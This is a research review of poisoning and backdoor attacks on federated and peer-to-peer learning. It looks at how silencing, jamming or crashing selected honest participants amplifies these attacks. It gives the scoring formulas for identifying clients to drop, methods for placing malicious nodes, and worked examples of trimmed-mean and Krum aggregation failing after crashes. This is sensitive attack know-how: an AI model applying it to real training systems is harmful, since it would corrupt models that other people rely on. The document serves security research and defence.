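If the backdoor grows faster when six neighbours are silent while the balance stays the same, the thinner network is responsible. If it grows faster when all the neighbours are active but the balance changes, the cause is the attacker's greater weight. Both could contribute, and the size of each effect would show which mattered more. The balance can be matched only approximately, because real updates differ in length and some nodes have two malicious neighbours or none.

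The attacker should be weak enough that crashes could still raise its score. With a single malicious node and less boosting, the score might settle below 100 per cent, and any lasting effect of the crashes would then be visible. Training would have to continue until the scores levelled off.

Each set-up should also include runs where only honest nodes fail, runs where the failing nodes are chosen at random from the whole network, and runs with no failures. Comparing the first two would show how much the attacker gains by sparing its own nodes. Runs at different failure levels should use the same graph, starting model and malicious positions, so that a lucky placement is not mistaken for an effect of failures. More than three repeats would help distinguish the smaller differences from chance.

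Researchers would need to record clean accuracy and attack success for every node in every round. They could then compare the same runs after a fixed number of rounds and at matched accuracy, instead of relying on experiments that may have used different attackers. Scoring honest nodes that have a malicious neighbour separately from those that don't would show whether crashes strengthen the backdoor where it enters the network or help it spread.

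The test should also include uneven data. In experiments without failures, Yar and colleagues found that the attack was more successful when each class was concentrated on fewer nodes. They attribute this to fewer honest nodes having enough correctly labelled examples to resist the boosted updates. Crashes could therefore help the attack considerably more in such a network.

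## What happens when an attacker drops selected clients in server-based federated learning?

Yar and colleagues gave every node the same mix of data, so it mattered little which neighbours dropped out. In the network Severi and colleagues studied, only a few clients hold examples of one class, so the choice of which clients to drop matters a great deal. Their attacker tries to ruin accuracy on that class and plants no trigger. The results can therefore show what an attacker gains by dropping clients whose data work against the attack, but not whether a trigger would then work more often.

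In her 2023 slides on the study, Nita-Rotaru describes the poisoning method as a backdoor attack. That term can mislead, because the malicious clients in the paper train on examples of the target class labelled as another class, which makes the model get ordinary inputs wrong.

Severi and colleagues used three datasets. They divided EMNIST's handwritten digits among 100 clients, and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and DBPedia-14 (text articles in 14 categories) among 60 clients each. In the main set-up, 15 clients, called *holders* here, have examples of the target class, and the server picks ten clients per round. The target class makes up at least half of each holder's data. Each reported figure is the mean of four trials.

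### How can an attacker tell which clients matter?

The attacker needs the shared model from each round and some examples of the target class. It uses them to measure the model's *loss* on the class, a number that falls as the predictions improve. If the traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can read each client's update and work out the model that this client alone produced. It then scores client *j* in round *t* as

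$$L_t^j = \ell(f_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(f_t^j, D^*)$$

where ℓ is the loss, $D^*$ is the attacker's set of examples, $f_{t-1}$ is the shared model before the round and $f_t^j$ is client *j*'s model after training. A high score means that training on this client's data made the model better at the class. The attacker averages each client's scores over the rounds in which it took part and drops the clients with the highest averages.

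When traffic is encrypted, the attacker can't work out $f_t^j$, so it uses the new shared model $f_t$ instead and gives every participant in the round the same score. One round reveals little, because most of the clients scored for an improvement did nothing to cause it. Over many rounds, however, holders should score higher than non-holders. In a network of 60 clients, a round that includes a given holder has 3.1 holders on average, while a round that includes a given non-holder has 2.3.

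That small difference was enough to make the method useful. After 30 rounds of encrypted traffic, the attacker's 15 highest-scoring clients included 10 of the 15 holders on DBPedia and 9 on FashionMNIST, compared with an average of 3.75 if it had picked 15 clients at random. On EMNIST it found only 4.75 holders, against 2.25 by chance. With unencrypted traffic, it found more than 14 on all three datasets in the same number of rounds.

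Severi and colleagues' hypothesis about forgetting would also explain why EMNIST is harder, since a class that the model forgets less leaves a weaker signal in the loss. The larger number of clients could explain only part of the difficulty. Each EMNIST client takes part in only three of the first 30 rounds on average, compared with five for the other datasets. But the attacker had found only seven holders on EMNIST by round 70, when the average client had taken part about seven times, compared with ten on FashionMNIST by round 40, when the average client had taken part almost as often.

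The attacker also can't wait indefinitely to start dropping clients, because the model keeps learning the class from honest clients. In the encrypted experiments, Severi and colleagues began dropping at round 30. The attacker could keep scoring clients after that and revise its list.

### Random and targeted dropping

Choosing which clients to drop gave the attacker a very large benefit on one dataset and a small one on another. The table gives accuracy on the target class at the end of training, which lasted 100 rounds for EMNIST and 200 for the other datasets.

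| Dataset | No attack | Five random clients dropped | Five identified clients dropped, encrypted traffic | Five identified clients dropped, plain traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 78% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| DBPedia | 53% | 54% | 6% | 1% |

On DBPedia, dropping five identified clients out of 60 left the model almost unable to recognise the class, while dropping five random ones had no visible effect. *Keep It Simple* (2023), a fault-tolerance study, also found that random losses had little effect. Cutting one client's participation by 75 per cent reduced the model's accuracy by less than 15 per cent, and the reduction was smaller if the client had less data.

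The collapse on DBPedia is larger than the missing data would suggest. Even if all five dropped clients were holders, ten other holders remained, and the share of rounds with no holder rose only from about 4 to 14 per cent. The encrypted attack also did as much damage as an attacker that knew five holders in advance and dropped them from the first round; both left 6 per cent. One would expect the encrypted attack to do less, because it identified holders imperfectly and began dropping clients 30 rounds later. Perhaps the attacker used its scores to drop the most useful holders, or revised its list and silenced more than five different holders during training.

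The damage varied with the class as well as the dataset. Severi and colleagues ran the same encrypted attack for 300 rounds against three classes from each dataset in turn. Accuracy on the DBPedia classes fell from 54 to 12 per cent, from 87 to 22 and from 60 to 12. Accuracy on the FashionMNIST classes fell much less, from 47 to 39 per cent, from 87 to 82 and from 95 to 94. On FashionMNIST, the class that the model had learned best lost the least accuracy.

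Across all the encrypted experiments, dropping clients reduced overall accuracy by about 1 per cent on average, but that average includes the EMNIST runs, in which the attack barely worked. In the 300-round DBPedia runs, overall accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points. DBPedia has 14 equal classes, so a loss of 47 points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by about 3.4 points. An operator might mistake that for ordinary variation, but testing each class separately would expose the problem.

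Shi and Sagduyu (2022) had already found, using a different selection method, that the choice of victim matters. In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, they simulated ten radio sensors that learned to classify signals. The shared model reached 94.4 per cent accuracy without an attack. Blocking one sensor's uploads left accuracy between 84.8 and 94.4 per cent, depending on the sensor. Blocking the sensor whose own model was worst did the most damage. Shi and Sagduyu reason that such a client probably has data that the others lack.

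Shi and Sagduyu also blocked downloads, so that a sensor kept training its own old model without receiving the shared one. Blocking the sensor with the most accurate model did the most damage, cutting the shared model's accuracy to 63.1 per cent. Unlike with a missing update, the server still receives the blocked client's model and averages it in. An attacker could therefore weaken honest training without reducing the number of honest contributions. Shi and Sagduyu did not combine either kind of jamming with poisoning.

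### Do dropping and poisoning reinforce each other?

Severi and colleagues tested dropping and poisoning together most fully on EMNIST. When the server accepted boosted updates unchanged, poisoning was more effective than dropping at every level they compared, even if the attacker knew in advance which clients held the target class. Dropping could add little to poisoning in this setting. With ten clients dropped and ten poisoned, accuracy on the target class was at or near zero, so the results can't show whether one attack strengthens the other.

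Clipping makes the test more informative because it removes most of the advantage of boosting. With each update clipped to a maximum length of 1 and unencrypted traffic, accuracy on the digit 0 after 100 rounds was as follows:

| | No clients poisoned | Seven clients poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| **No clients dropped** | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| **Seven clients dropped** | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Dropping alone lowered accuracy by 0.21, from 0.80 to 0.59, and poisoning alone lowered it by 0.14, to 0.66. If the losses added up, the combined attack would leave an accuracy of 0.80 − 0.21 − 0.14 = 0.45. If each attack instead removed a fixed proportion of the remaining accuracy, it would leave 0.80 × (0.59/0.80) × (0.66/0.80), or about 0.49. The measured accuracy was 0.40, lower than both, so the two attacks may have reinforced each other.

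Four trials per cell support only part of that. The combined attack did 19 points more damage than dropping alone and 26 more than poisoning alone, which would be convincing unless single trials typically varied by more than about ten points. The 5-point gap between 0.45 and 0.40 is much harder to trust because it depends on four averages, each with its own error. If the trials were independent, their standard deviation would have to be about 2 points or less for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

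Severi and colleagues do not report the spread between trials for these cells, but the random-dropping runs allow a rough estimate. Dropping 0, 5, 10 or 15 random EMNIST clients left average accuracies of 80, 82, 81 and 82 per cent. If random dropping has no effect, the 2-point differences between these four-trial averages are due to chance, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points between single trials. Runs under attack probably vary more, because the outcome also depends on which clients the attacker happens to find. There is therefore good evidence that the combined attack does more damage than either part alone, but only weak evidence that it does more than the two parts' separate effects added together.

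The comparison is also unequal because the combined attacker interferes with 14 clients, while each single attack interferes with seven. In the runs without clipping, dropping ten identified clients left 50 per cent accuracy on the class, and dropping 15 left 2 per cent. Dropping 14 might therefore have done more damage than dropping seven and poisoning seven. An attacker's preference would depend on whether it is easier to block a client or to control one.

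The combination seems to work because it removes much of the training that directly contradicts the malicious clients. Suppose that seven of the 100 clients are malicious and that the attacker drops seven of the 15 true holders. Only eight holders remain, so the contradicting training falls by almost half. The malicious share of the clients that can still reach the server rises only from 7 to 7.5 per cent, which is far too little to matter. A backdoor whose trigger is an added pattern has no holders, so dropping seven of the 100 clients would probably do very little for it.

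Encryption weakened the combined attack on EMNIST without stopping it. In encrypted runs, dropping ten clients left accuracy on the digit 0 at 76 per cent, and adding ten poisoned clients lowered it to 44 per cent, even with clipping. On DBPedia, with five clients dropped and five poisoned, accuracy was zero on all three classes. Neither experiment includes a run with poisoning alone, so the results can't show how much of the damage required both attacks. Severi and colleagues also propose a defence that selects useful clients more often, which recovered much of the lost accuracy when combined with clipping.

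Timing also mattered, and dropping appeared more effective than poisoning in runs of only 50 rounds. This presumably refers to the runs with clipping, since without it a few poisoned clients still did severe damage. Severi and colleagues explain that a model early in training must see some examples of a class before it can begin to learn it, and dropping delays those examples. The difference shrank later in training. Timing may work the other way for backdoors, because the boosted backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked best when the model had nearly converged. An attacker that wants both effects might have to keep clients silent for much longer than a short burst.

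### How could honest updates go missing in practice?

The simulations delete the chosen updates, but a real attacker would need one of the methods described earlier, such as jamming a wireless link or compromising a router. Severi and colleagues consider such attacks most relevant when a government or company has influence over a network and its targets live in one area. They give the example of an attack on a word-prediction model that targets speakers of a minority language. The attacker could remove most of the relevant data by blocking a region, without scoring individual clients.

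The attacker would also have to avoid notice over many rounds. Nita-Rotaru points out that network partitions are difficult to create and can be detected, and that the interference has to continue because training is iterative. However, servers expect to lose some clients. In *Flamingo* (2023), a protocol for combining updates privately, the server continues without clients that miss a deadline, which might be as short as one second. A blocked update could then look like a late one from a slow phone. Repeated silence from the same clients would be more suspicious, but someone would have to track which clients were missing to notice it.

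In a FashionMNIST experiment with encrypted traffic, an attacker that could observe only 20 of the 60 clients and drop ten still reduced accuracy on the target class by 43.6 per cent relative to its original level. If accuracy started at the 55 per cent reported elsewhere for this dataset, it fell to about 31 per cent. The attack did more damage when the attacker could see more clients or when the visible group was more likely to include holders. Adding poisoned clients always increased the damage.

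Encrypted wireless traffic can also reveal what type of neural network a client is training, as well as who took part. *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) inferred the type from patterns in encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, with an F1-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 98 per cent for types included in the attack's training data. This does not reveal which classes a client has in its data, so it wouldn't replace the scoring method, but it undermines the idea that encrypting the updates leaves an observer with no useful information.

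The size of the network may be a more serious obstacle. According to *Flamingo*, typical deployments have between 100,000 and 10 million clients, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round. If a network has a million clients and the server picks 500 in each of 5,000 rounds, each client takes part 2.5 times on average. The attacker would then have very few scores to average for each client, and silencing five clients would achieve nothing. The results of Severi and colleagues apply more naturally to small networks, or to large ones in which the relevant clients share a location or a provider.

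Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, jammed selected clients on a real 5G testbed with three client devices. When the server waited for clients' contributions before updating the model, a jammed round took 243 seconds on average instead of 44 for one type of model, but final accuracy barely changed (89.4 per cent with jamming, 89.2 without). When the server updated the model as contributions arrived, continuous jamming raised the test loss by 6.66. With another type of model, the loss kept rising for about 15 updates after a short burst of jamming ended, then returned almost to normal.

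The experiment included no malicious updates, but its results suggest that a server that does not wait may stay vulnerable to them for some time after the jamming stops.

### Have later studies combined the two attacks?

The most detailed later experiment has no server and no backdoor. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated 100 vehicles that exchange models with their neighbours and learn to separate malicious safety messages from ordinary ones. The attacker cuts off some vehicles' incoming connections and flips the labels in some vehicles' training data, usually choosing the best-performing vehicles for both. They measured average accuracy over all the vehicles.

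Jamming and label flipping sometimes reinforced each other strongly. Average accuracy was 80 per cent without an attack. Jamming 20 to 30 vehicles lowered it by 2 or 3 points, and flipping every label on 47 vehicles lowered it by 14. Flipping the labels on 47 and jamming 25 lowered it by 32 points, to 48 per cent, nearly twice the sum of the separate losses. With only 25 vehicles poisoned, jamming 25 lowered accuracy from 74 to 72 per cent, slightly less than jamming alone did. With 70 poisoned, accuracy was already 53 per cent, close to guessing on a task with two possible answers, and jamming 47 vehicles raised it to 56 per cent.

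Demir and colleagues attribute the improvement to jamming that cuts off vehicles with misleading models. This is supported by another part of their study, in which they chose vehicles by their position in the network and apparently jammed and poisoned the same ones. When they flipped every label, accuracy was slightly higher under this combined attack than under poisoning alone in eight of nine comparisons. An attacker that isolates its own malicious participants also limits their influence.

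This explanation doesn't fully account for the strongest interaction. With 25 vehicles jammed and half of the labels flipped, accuracy was 60 per cent when 47 vehicles were poisoned but 71 per cent when 70 were. Without jamming, poisoning 70 vehicles reduced accuracy slightly more than poisoning 47, as expected. Demir and colleagues suggest that flipping labels on weak vehicles may accidentally improve them, but that should have helped in the runs without jamming too. They do not report how much the results vary between runs, so the unusually large losses with 47 poisoned vehicles need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. They leave backdoors to future work.

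*Coordinated Jamming and Poisoning Attack Detection and Mitigation in Wireless Federated Learning Networks* (Barkatsa, Diamanti and colleagues, 2025) focuses on detecting the same combination of attacks, and limiting the damage, in a wireless network with a server.

Experiments that vary the number of malicious clients give an indirect estimate of how dropping honest clients affects backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023) measured a boosted backdoor on CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round. After ten rounds of attack, the success rate was 69 per cent with one malicious client, 82 with two, 84 with three and 86 with four. If an attacker with one malicious client drops five of the nine honest ones and the server averages the remaining five updates, the malicious share is 20 per cent, the same as with two malicious clients out of ten. Attack success might therefore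 rise from about 69 to 82 per cent, and dropping more clients would add only a few points. This estimate assumes that honest clients are interchangeable and that a second malicious client only increases the malicious share of the average.

Some backdoors would gain even less from the removal of honest clients. *Let's Focus* (2024) tested one malicious client in a group of ten and in a group of five, and doubling the malicious share did not double attack success. That attack exploits layers of the model that stay frozen during training, so honest updates can't change them.

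No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well a backdoor trigger works when an attacker silences selected honest clients in server-based federated learning. The experiment would not require radio equipment. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* notes that researchers can imitate jamming realistically by dropping a share of the messages or forcing timeouts in each round, and that they could add this to almost any existing backdoor test.

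## How does the shape of the network change the effect?

With a server, every client is one step from the shared model, so a malicious client gains nothing from its position. In a peer-to-peer network, a backdoor has to travel from node to node. A crash can either weaken the honest nodes along the backdoor's route or remove the route.

Experiments mostly use three types of graph. In a *random* (Erdős–Rényi) graph, every possible link has the same chance of existing, so most nodes have similar numbers of neighbours. A *small-world* (Watts–Strogatz) graph, like the one in Yar and colleagues' failure experiment, has mostly local links plus some long ones that act as shortcuts. A *scale-free* (Barabási–Albert) graph grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a few *hubs* with very many neighbours and many nodes with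 few.

### Which nodes are worth taking over?

Yar and colleagues tried four measures for placing malicious nodes. A node's *degree* is its number of neighbours. *PageRank*, originally a way to rank web pages, gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores and few other links. *Effective network size* discounts neighbours that already know each other. For a node with *n* neighbours and *t* links among them, it is

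$$e = n - \frac{2t}{n}$$

The *clustering coefficient* is the share of possible links among a node's neighbours that actually exist.

A graph of eight nodes shows how these measures differ. H links to A, B, L and X. A also links to B, and X links to P. P, Q and R all link to each other. H is the hub, L is a *leaf* (a node with one neighbour), and X is a *bridge* between the two halves. H has four neighbours with one link among them, so its effective network size is 4 − 2/4 = 3.5. Its neighbours could have six links among them, so its clustering coefficient is 1/6.

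The last column below comes from a simple model of how a backdoor spreads. One malicious node always sends a fully backdoored model, which has a backdoor strength of 1. In each round, every honest node averages its own strength with its neighbours', and honest training then removes a tenth of the result. The column shows the average strength across the seven honest nodes once the values have settled.

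| Node taken over | Degree | PageRank | Effective network size | Clustering | Average backdoor strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (hub) | 4 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| P | 3 | 0.16 | 2.3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| X (bridge) | 2 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A or B | 2 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Q or R | 2 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| L (leaf) | 1 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The hub ranks highest on every measure except clustering. The bridge scores almost the same as A and Q on degree and PageRank, but higher on effective network size. A malicious bridge does more damage than a malicious A or Q because it reaches both halves of the network directly. Clustering is highest for nodes in tightly connected corners of the graph, which are poor places to start an attack.

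In the experiments, the best placement measure depended on when training stopped. On the small-world graph at round 70, PageRank placement raised attack success from 34 per cent with random placement to about 42 per cent, and the other measures helped less. By round 110, effective network size did better than PageRank, at 90 per cent against 83. After 150 rounds every method exceeded 94 per cent. An attacker that could see only 20 per cent of the nodes still planted the backdoor.

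### Why did the ranking of the graphs reverse?

In the January 2023 version of their paper, Yar and colleagues concluded that simpler graphs are more prone to backdoors. They compared three 60-node networks at round 70, each with three malicious nodes:

| Graph | Average degree | Clean accuracy, no attack | Attack success, random placement | Attack success, PageRank placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
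| Erdős–Rényi | 5.5 | 96% | 42% | 75% |
| Watts–Strogatz | 12 | 92% | 34% | 42% |
| Barabási–Albert | 19.2 | 88% | 23% | 41% |

The later version compares the networks at matched accuracy and finds that the Barabási–Albert graph is the most vulnerable, because an attacker can take over its hubs.

Both findings can be true because the networks train at different speeds. At round 70, the Erdős–Rényi network was further along in all of its training. When the two networks are compared at the same accuracy, the Barabási–Albert network has trained for more rounds, so its malicious nodes have had more time to implant the backdoor.

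Neither comparison isolates the shape of the graph, because the average node in the Barabási–Albert network has more than three times as many neighbours as in the Erdős–Rényi one. Under random placement, this should matter less than the neighbour counts suggest, because a node with more neighbours also averages more updates. An honest node has on average about 0.28 malicious neighbours in the Erdős–Rényi graph and 0.98 in the Barabási–Albert graph, but with a boosting factor of 10, the average malicious weight is roughly 0.43 and 0.48 respectively. The gap between 42 and 23 per cent therefore probably has another cause. Faster training may explain it, or the sparse graph may concentrate the malicious weight on about a quarter of the honest nodes and affect them very strongly.

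The Barabási–Albert network was also unusual for its type. Its total of 576 links is consistent with each new node adding 12 links, so it probably had no leaves.

### Placing several attackers together

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, compare shapes more fairly, using six types of 50-node graph that all have an average degree of roughly four to five. Five malicious nodes stamped a white square on a fifth of their handwritten digits and relabelled them as 0, but did not boost their updates.

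Gabrielli and Tolomei's placement method scores the malicious nodes as a set, because two hubs with the same neighbours largely duplicate each other's work. Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight that node *i* gives to node *k* in one round. The matrix power $W^t$ then gives the weight that reaches *i* from *k* through chains of *t* steps. For malicious nodes *B*, honest nodes *H* and *T* rounds, the score is

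$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}$$

The score is the total malicious weight that reaches an average honest node during training. The attacker adds the node that raises the score most, repeats this until it has used its budget, and then tries swapping nodes one at a time. The attacker needs to know the graph but doesn't have to train anything.

The table gives average attack success after 30 rounds, over five runs. MaxSpAN-FL is an earlier method that keeps malicious nodes far apart.

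| Graph | Random | Highest degree | MaxSpAN-FL | Optimised score, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques (tight groups joined in a ring) | 39% | 37% | 43% | 44% |
| Dragonfly (tight groups with more links between them) | 41% | 39% | 46% | 45% |
| Scale-free | 20% | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Uneven communities | 27% | 56% | 30% | 65% |
| Core and periphery | 17% | 50% | 32% | 61% |
| Random geometric (links between nearby nodes) | 32% | 29% | 36% | 49% |

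Among networks of similar density, the scale-free network was one of the safest when the attacker chose nodes at random but one of the most exposed when it chose them well. This supports the explanation that hubs made the Barabási–Albert graph vulnerable in the peer-to-peer study, although this comparison was also made after a fixed number of rounds. On the random geometric graph, choosing nodes by degree worked no better than choosing them at random, perhaps because the best-connected nodes were close together and covered the same area. The optimised score's lead over degree on the scale-free graph is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval around its 60 per cent is about 10 points either way.

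The weights in these experiments also limit hubs' influence. Each link has a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the degrees of the two nodes it connects. With these weights, leaf L in the eight-node graph would give the hub a weight of 1/5, instead of the 1/2 it gives in a plain average. Hubs may therefore be even more valuable to an attacker in networks that use plain averages.

The placement of malicious nodes can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the BALANCE defence, a node rejects any neighbour's model that is too far from its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested it on 20 nodes, four of them malicious. Moving the four from their positions in the original BALANCE tests to optimised ones raised attack success from 39 to nearly 100 per cent on a random graph, and from 16 to 82 per cent on a ring.

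No nodes failed in any of these experiments, and the attacker could not change the graph. In principle, an attacker could recalculate the score with each honest node removed in turn and use the results to decide which to crash. Gabrielli and Tolomei leave the study of networks that change over time for future work.

### Nodes that leave and return

Churn is the only kind of disruption that researchers have tested alongside different graphs and attacker positions. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* studied networks of 100 or 150 nodes in which each node passes its model, or a piece of it, to one neighbour at a time. Up to 30 per cent of the nodes were malicious and trained on images with an added pattern.

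Position mattered far more on some graphs than on others. On a graph where degrees followed a Zipf law, with a few very well-connected nodes and many with one or two neighbours, malicious nodes with the highest degree did much more damage than random ones. Attack success was 48 points higher on average, but clean accuracy was 38 points lower, so the attack was hardly hidden. Many honest nodes on such a graph may have had only a malicious hub to learn from. On a small-world graph, the choice of nodes changed both measures by only a few points. (The paper gives the two changes as 6 points and 1 point, but its results and its conclusion disagree about which is which.)

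In the churn experiments, each node had a 20 per cent chance of being online in any round. Training was slower, but the final results were mostly close to those without churn. When nodes sent whole models rather than pieces, churn weakened the attack. Position still mattered on the Zipf graph, where 40 random malicious nodes did only about 5 per cent more harm than the 20 with the highest degree.

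These results are weak evidence about a combined attack, because the malicious nodes went offline as often as the honest ones. If the attacker had kept all 45 of its nodes online, about 21 of the 105 honest nodes would have been online with them in a typical round, and the malicious share would have been 68 per cent instead of 30. The researchers planned to test attackers that are always online in a later version of the study.

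### When do missing links contain a backdoor?

Results from graphs with fewer links indirectly suggest what happens when a network loses links. In *CACTUS*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted a backdoor, triggered by a cough in the recording, in a network that learned to recognise spoken words. Three of its ten nodes were malicious. After 20 rounds, average attack success across the honest nodes was 15 per cent on a ring, 44 per cent on random graphs with an average degree of four, 55 per cent on random graphs with an average degree of six, and 51 per cent when every node was connected to every other.

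Feng and Stiller suggest that a backdoor needs more steps to cross a sparse network, while a dense one dilutes it with more honest updates. If so, losing links in a dense network would help an attacker until few routes remained, and further losses would hinder the attacker. This could reconcile their results with those of Yar and colleagues, in whose experiments nodes still had about six neighbours each after the heaviest failures.

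However, the evidence for the first half of that pattern is weak. Each figure is an average over nine aggregation rules. In the fully connected network, attack success was 95 per cent with plain averaging and below 1 per cent with two of the other rules. A change in one rule's result could move the average by ten points, so the 4-point difference between 55 and 51 per cent may mean very little. The drop to 15 per cent on a ring is much larger, but it doesn't measure the effect of crashes, since the ring was sparse from the start and all ten nodes kept training.

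Bouchiha and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on a ring. In their runs with motion-sensor data and no defence, attack success peaked at 98 per cent on the ring, the highest of six graphs, compared with 65 per cent on a 50-node graph where every node had ten neighbours. But they report the result for the worst-affected honest node, not the average. A node on a ring has only two neighbours, so one malicious neighbour has a lot of influence on it, while nodes further round may be almost unaffected. In a ring experiment by Gabrielli and Tolomei with a single malicious node, the backdoor survived only within a few steps of its source.

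The clean nodes further away may also help with recovery. In tests by Bouchiha and colleagues, several defences suppressed the backdoor within 16 to 24 rounds on the ring but had not suppressed it after 50 rounds on graphs with more shortcuts.

A fully connected network has no bridges, so crashing honest nodes cannot block the backdoor's route and can only raise the malicious share. In Feng and Stiller's experiments, attack success rose from 51 per cent with three malicious nodes out of ten to 82 per cent with five. If an attacker with three nodes crashed four of the seven honest ones, it would also control half of the remaining nodes, and its success might rise by a similar amount. But the number of nodes also seems to matter. With the malicious share held at 30 per cent, attack success fell from 51 per cent with 10 nodes to 34 per cent with 20 and 6 per cent with 50.

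### Removing a leaf, a bridge or a hub

The eight-node graph shows how these effects combine when the attacker chooses one honest node to crash. Suppose B is malicious. Before any crash, A is the worst-affected honest node, at 0.65. The table compares the six surviving honest nodes with and without the crash, using the same model as before.

| Node crashed | Average strength without the crash | Average strength with the crash | Highest strength with the crash |
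|---|---|---|---|
| L (leaf) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| X (bridge) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| H (hub) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

Crashing the leaf helps the attacker slightly throughout the network. The hub now averages four models instead of five, so B's weight there rises from 1/5 to 1/4, and the backdoor can still reach everyone. The gain would be larger if the leaf held rare data that contradicted the backdoor. No experiment appears to have crashed chosen leaves during a backdoor attack. The random failures tested by Yar and colleagues come closest, since most of those failures probably left the network connected.

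Crashing the bridge has the same direct effect on the hub, but it also separates the two halves of the network. H, A and L lose the honest correction that came from P, Q and R, so the backdoor gets stronger on their side. The backdoor can no longer reach P, Q and R, so the average falls slightly even though the three exposed nodes are worse off. With a second malicious node at Q, each side has one, and crashing the bridge raises the average from 0.62 to 0.68. Cutting a network in two therefore helps an attacker that already has a node in each part. Nobody seems to have tested this with a backdoor, but in Demir and colleagues' vehicle experiments, isolating poisoned vehicles tended to limit the damage, which supports the argument that a split can contain an attack.

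Removing the hub has the most extreme effect. A's only remaining neighbour is B, so the malicious weight in A's average rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The attacker can no longer reach the other survivors, and the average across all survivors falls by half. An attacker targeting one particular node might accept this, but one trying to spread the backdoor widely would do better to take over the hub than to crash it.

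In *Robustness of Decentralised Learning to Nodes and Data Disruption*, Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024) removed hubs from a larger network, though without an attacker. Their scale-free graph had 100 nodes and was built by adding nodes with two links each. Removing the ten most central nodes broke it into many pieces, the two largest with 29 and 25 nodes, and left many nodes with no neighbours. A malicious node in the largest piece could then have spread a backdoor to at most 28 of the other 89 remaining nodes.

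Losing the hubs did little harm to ordinary training in the largest piece, where clean accuracy ended only about 1 per cent below that of an undisturbed network. Isolated nodes lost 10 to 20 per cent. An operator who watched only the largest piece might not notice from its accuracy that the hubs had gone. When the hubs held no data and only passed on averaged models, the largest piece learned slightly better if they were missing from the start. Palmieri and colleagues attribute this to hubs averaging very different models early in training. A thinner network also learned faster in the attack-free runs of Yar and colleagues.

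The timing of a crash probably matters too. In the experiments of Palmieri and colleagues, nodes that became isolated when the hubs disappeared kept much of what they had learned, and still performed much better than nodes that had been alone from the beginning. A backdoor that had already spread might persist in the same way, although the isolated nodes' own images helped to refresh their knowledge of ordinary digits and would not refresh a trigger. In the eight-node model, if the hub crashes after the backdoor has settled, the backdoor's strength at the leaf falls from 0.42 to 0.15 over the next ten rounds. If the hub crashes before the attack begins, the backdoor never reaches the leaf.

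## When do missing participants break robust aggregation?

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) proves that one malicious participant that knows the other updates can make a plain average of all updates equal any vector it chooses. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that withstands a certain number of malicious updates. That number depends on how many updates arrive, so an attacker may be able to break the rule by disabling honest participants, without adding malicious ones.

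Suppose a server expects ten updates, two of them malicious, and four honest participants crash. The malicious share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Whether robust aggregation still works depends on the aggregation rule and, in one case, on how the server rounds a fraction.

### Trimmed mean

The *trimmed mean* treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the values received for that parameter, removes a fraction β from each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a guarantee for this method that requires β to be at least the malicious share and less than a half.

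Suppose that, for one parameter, the eight honest participants send −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 0, and both malicious participants send 10. With β at 20 per cent, the server removes the two lowest values, −3 and −2, and the two highest, both 10s. The remaining six values average 0.83.

Now the participants that sent −3, 0, 0 and 3 crash. The four remaining honest values still average 0, but 20 per cent of the six values left is 1.2, so a server that rounds down removes only one value from each end. One of the attackers' 10s stays in the average, which becomes 3. If the attackers had sent 1,000 instead, the result would have been 250.5, so the rule no longer limits how far they can move it.

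A server that always removes two values from each end is left with 1 and 2, which average 1.5. Larger malicious values would not change this average. The rule still works after five crashes, when it returns the median of the five remaining values. After a sixth crash, only four values remain and the rule removes them all.

When two of ten participants are malicious, a server that trims 20% of the values from each end removes both malicious values. If the server rounds down, the first crash already lets one through, because 20% of nine is 1.8 and the server trims only one value from each end. Rounding to the nearest whole number delays the failure until the third crash, and rounding up delays it until the fifth. A published trimming percentage therefore doesn't fully specify how many crashes the rule can survive.

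Yin and colleagues point out that the median needs no estimate of the malicious share, so there is no percentage to choose. Honest values still have to be in the majority. In the example, the median rises from 0.5 with ten updates to 1.5 with six.

### Krum

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one whole update instead of combining values parameter by parameter. Given *n* updates, of which at most *f* are malicious, the server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It keeps the update with the lowest score.

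Krum ignores the most distant updates because, if every distance counted, some malicious participants could send extreme updates that moved the centre of the whole set away from the honest ones. Another could then send an update at that centre, and Krum would select it.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives as *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3. With two malicious participants, the server needs at least seven updates. If it starts with ten, it still has enough after three crashes, but a fourth leaves six, which is too few.

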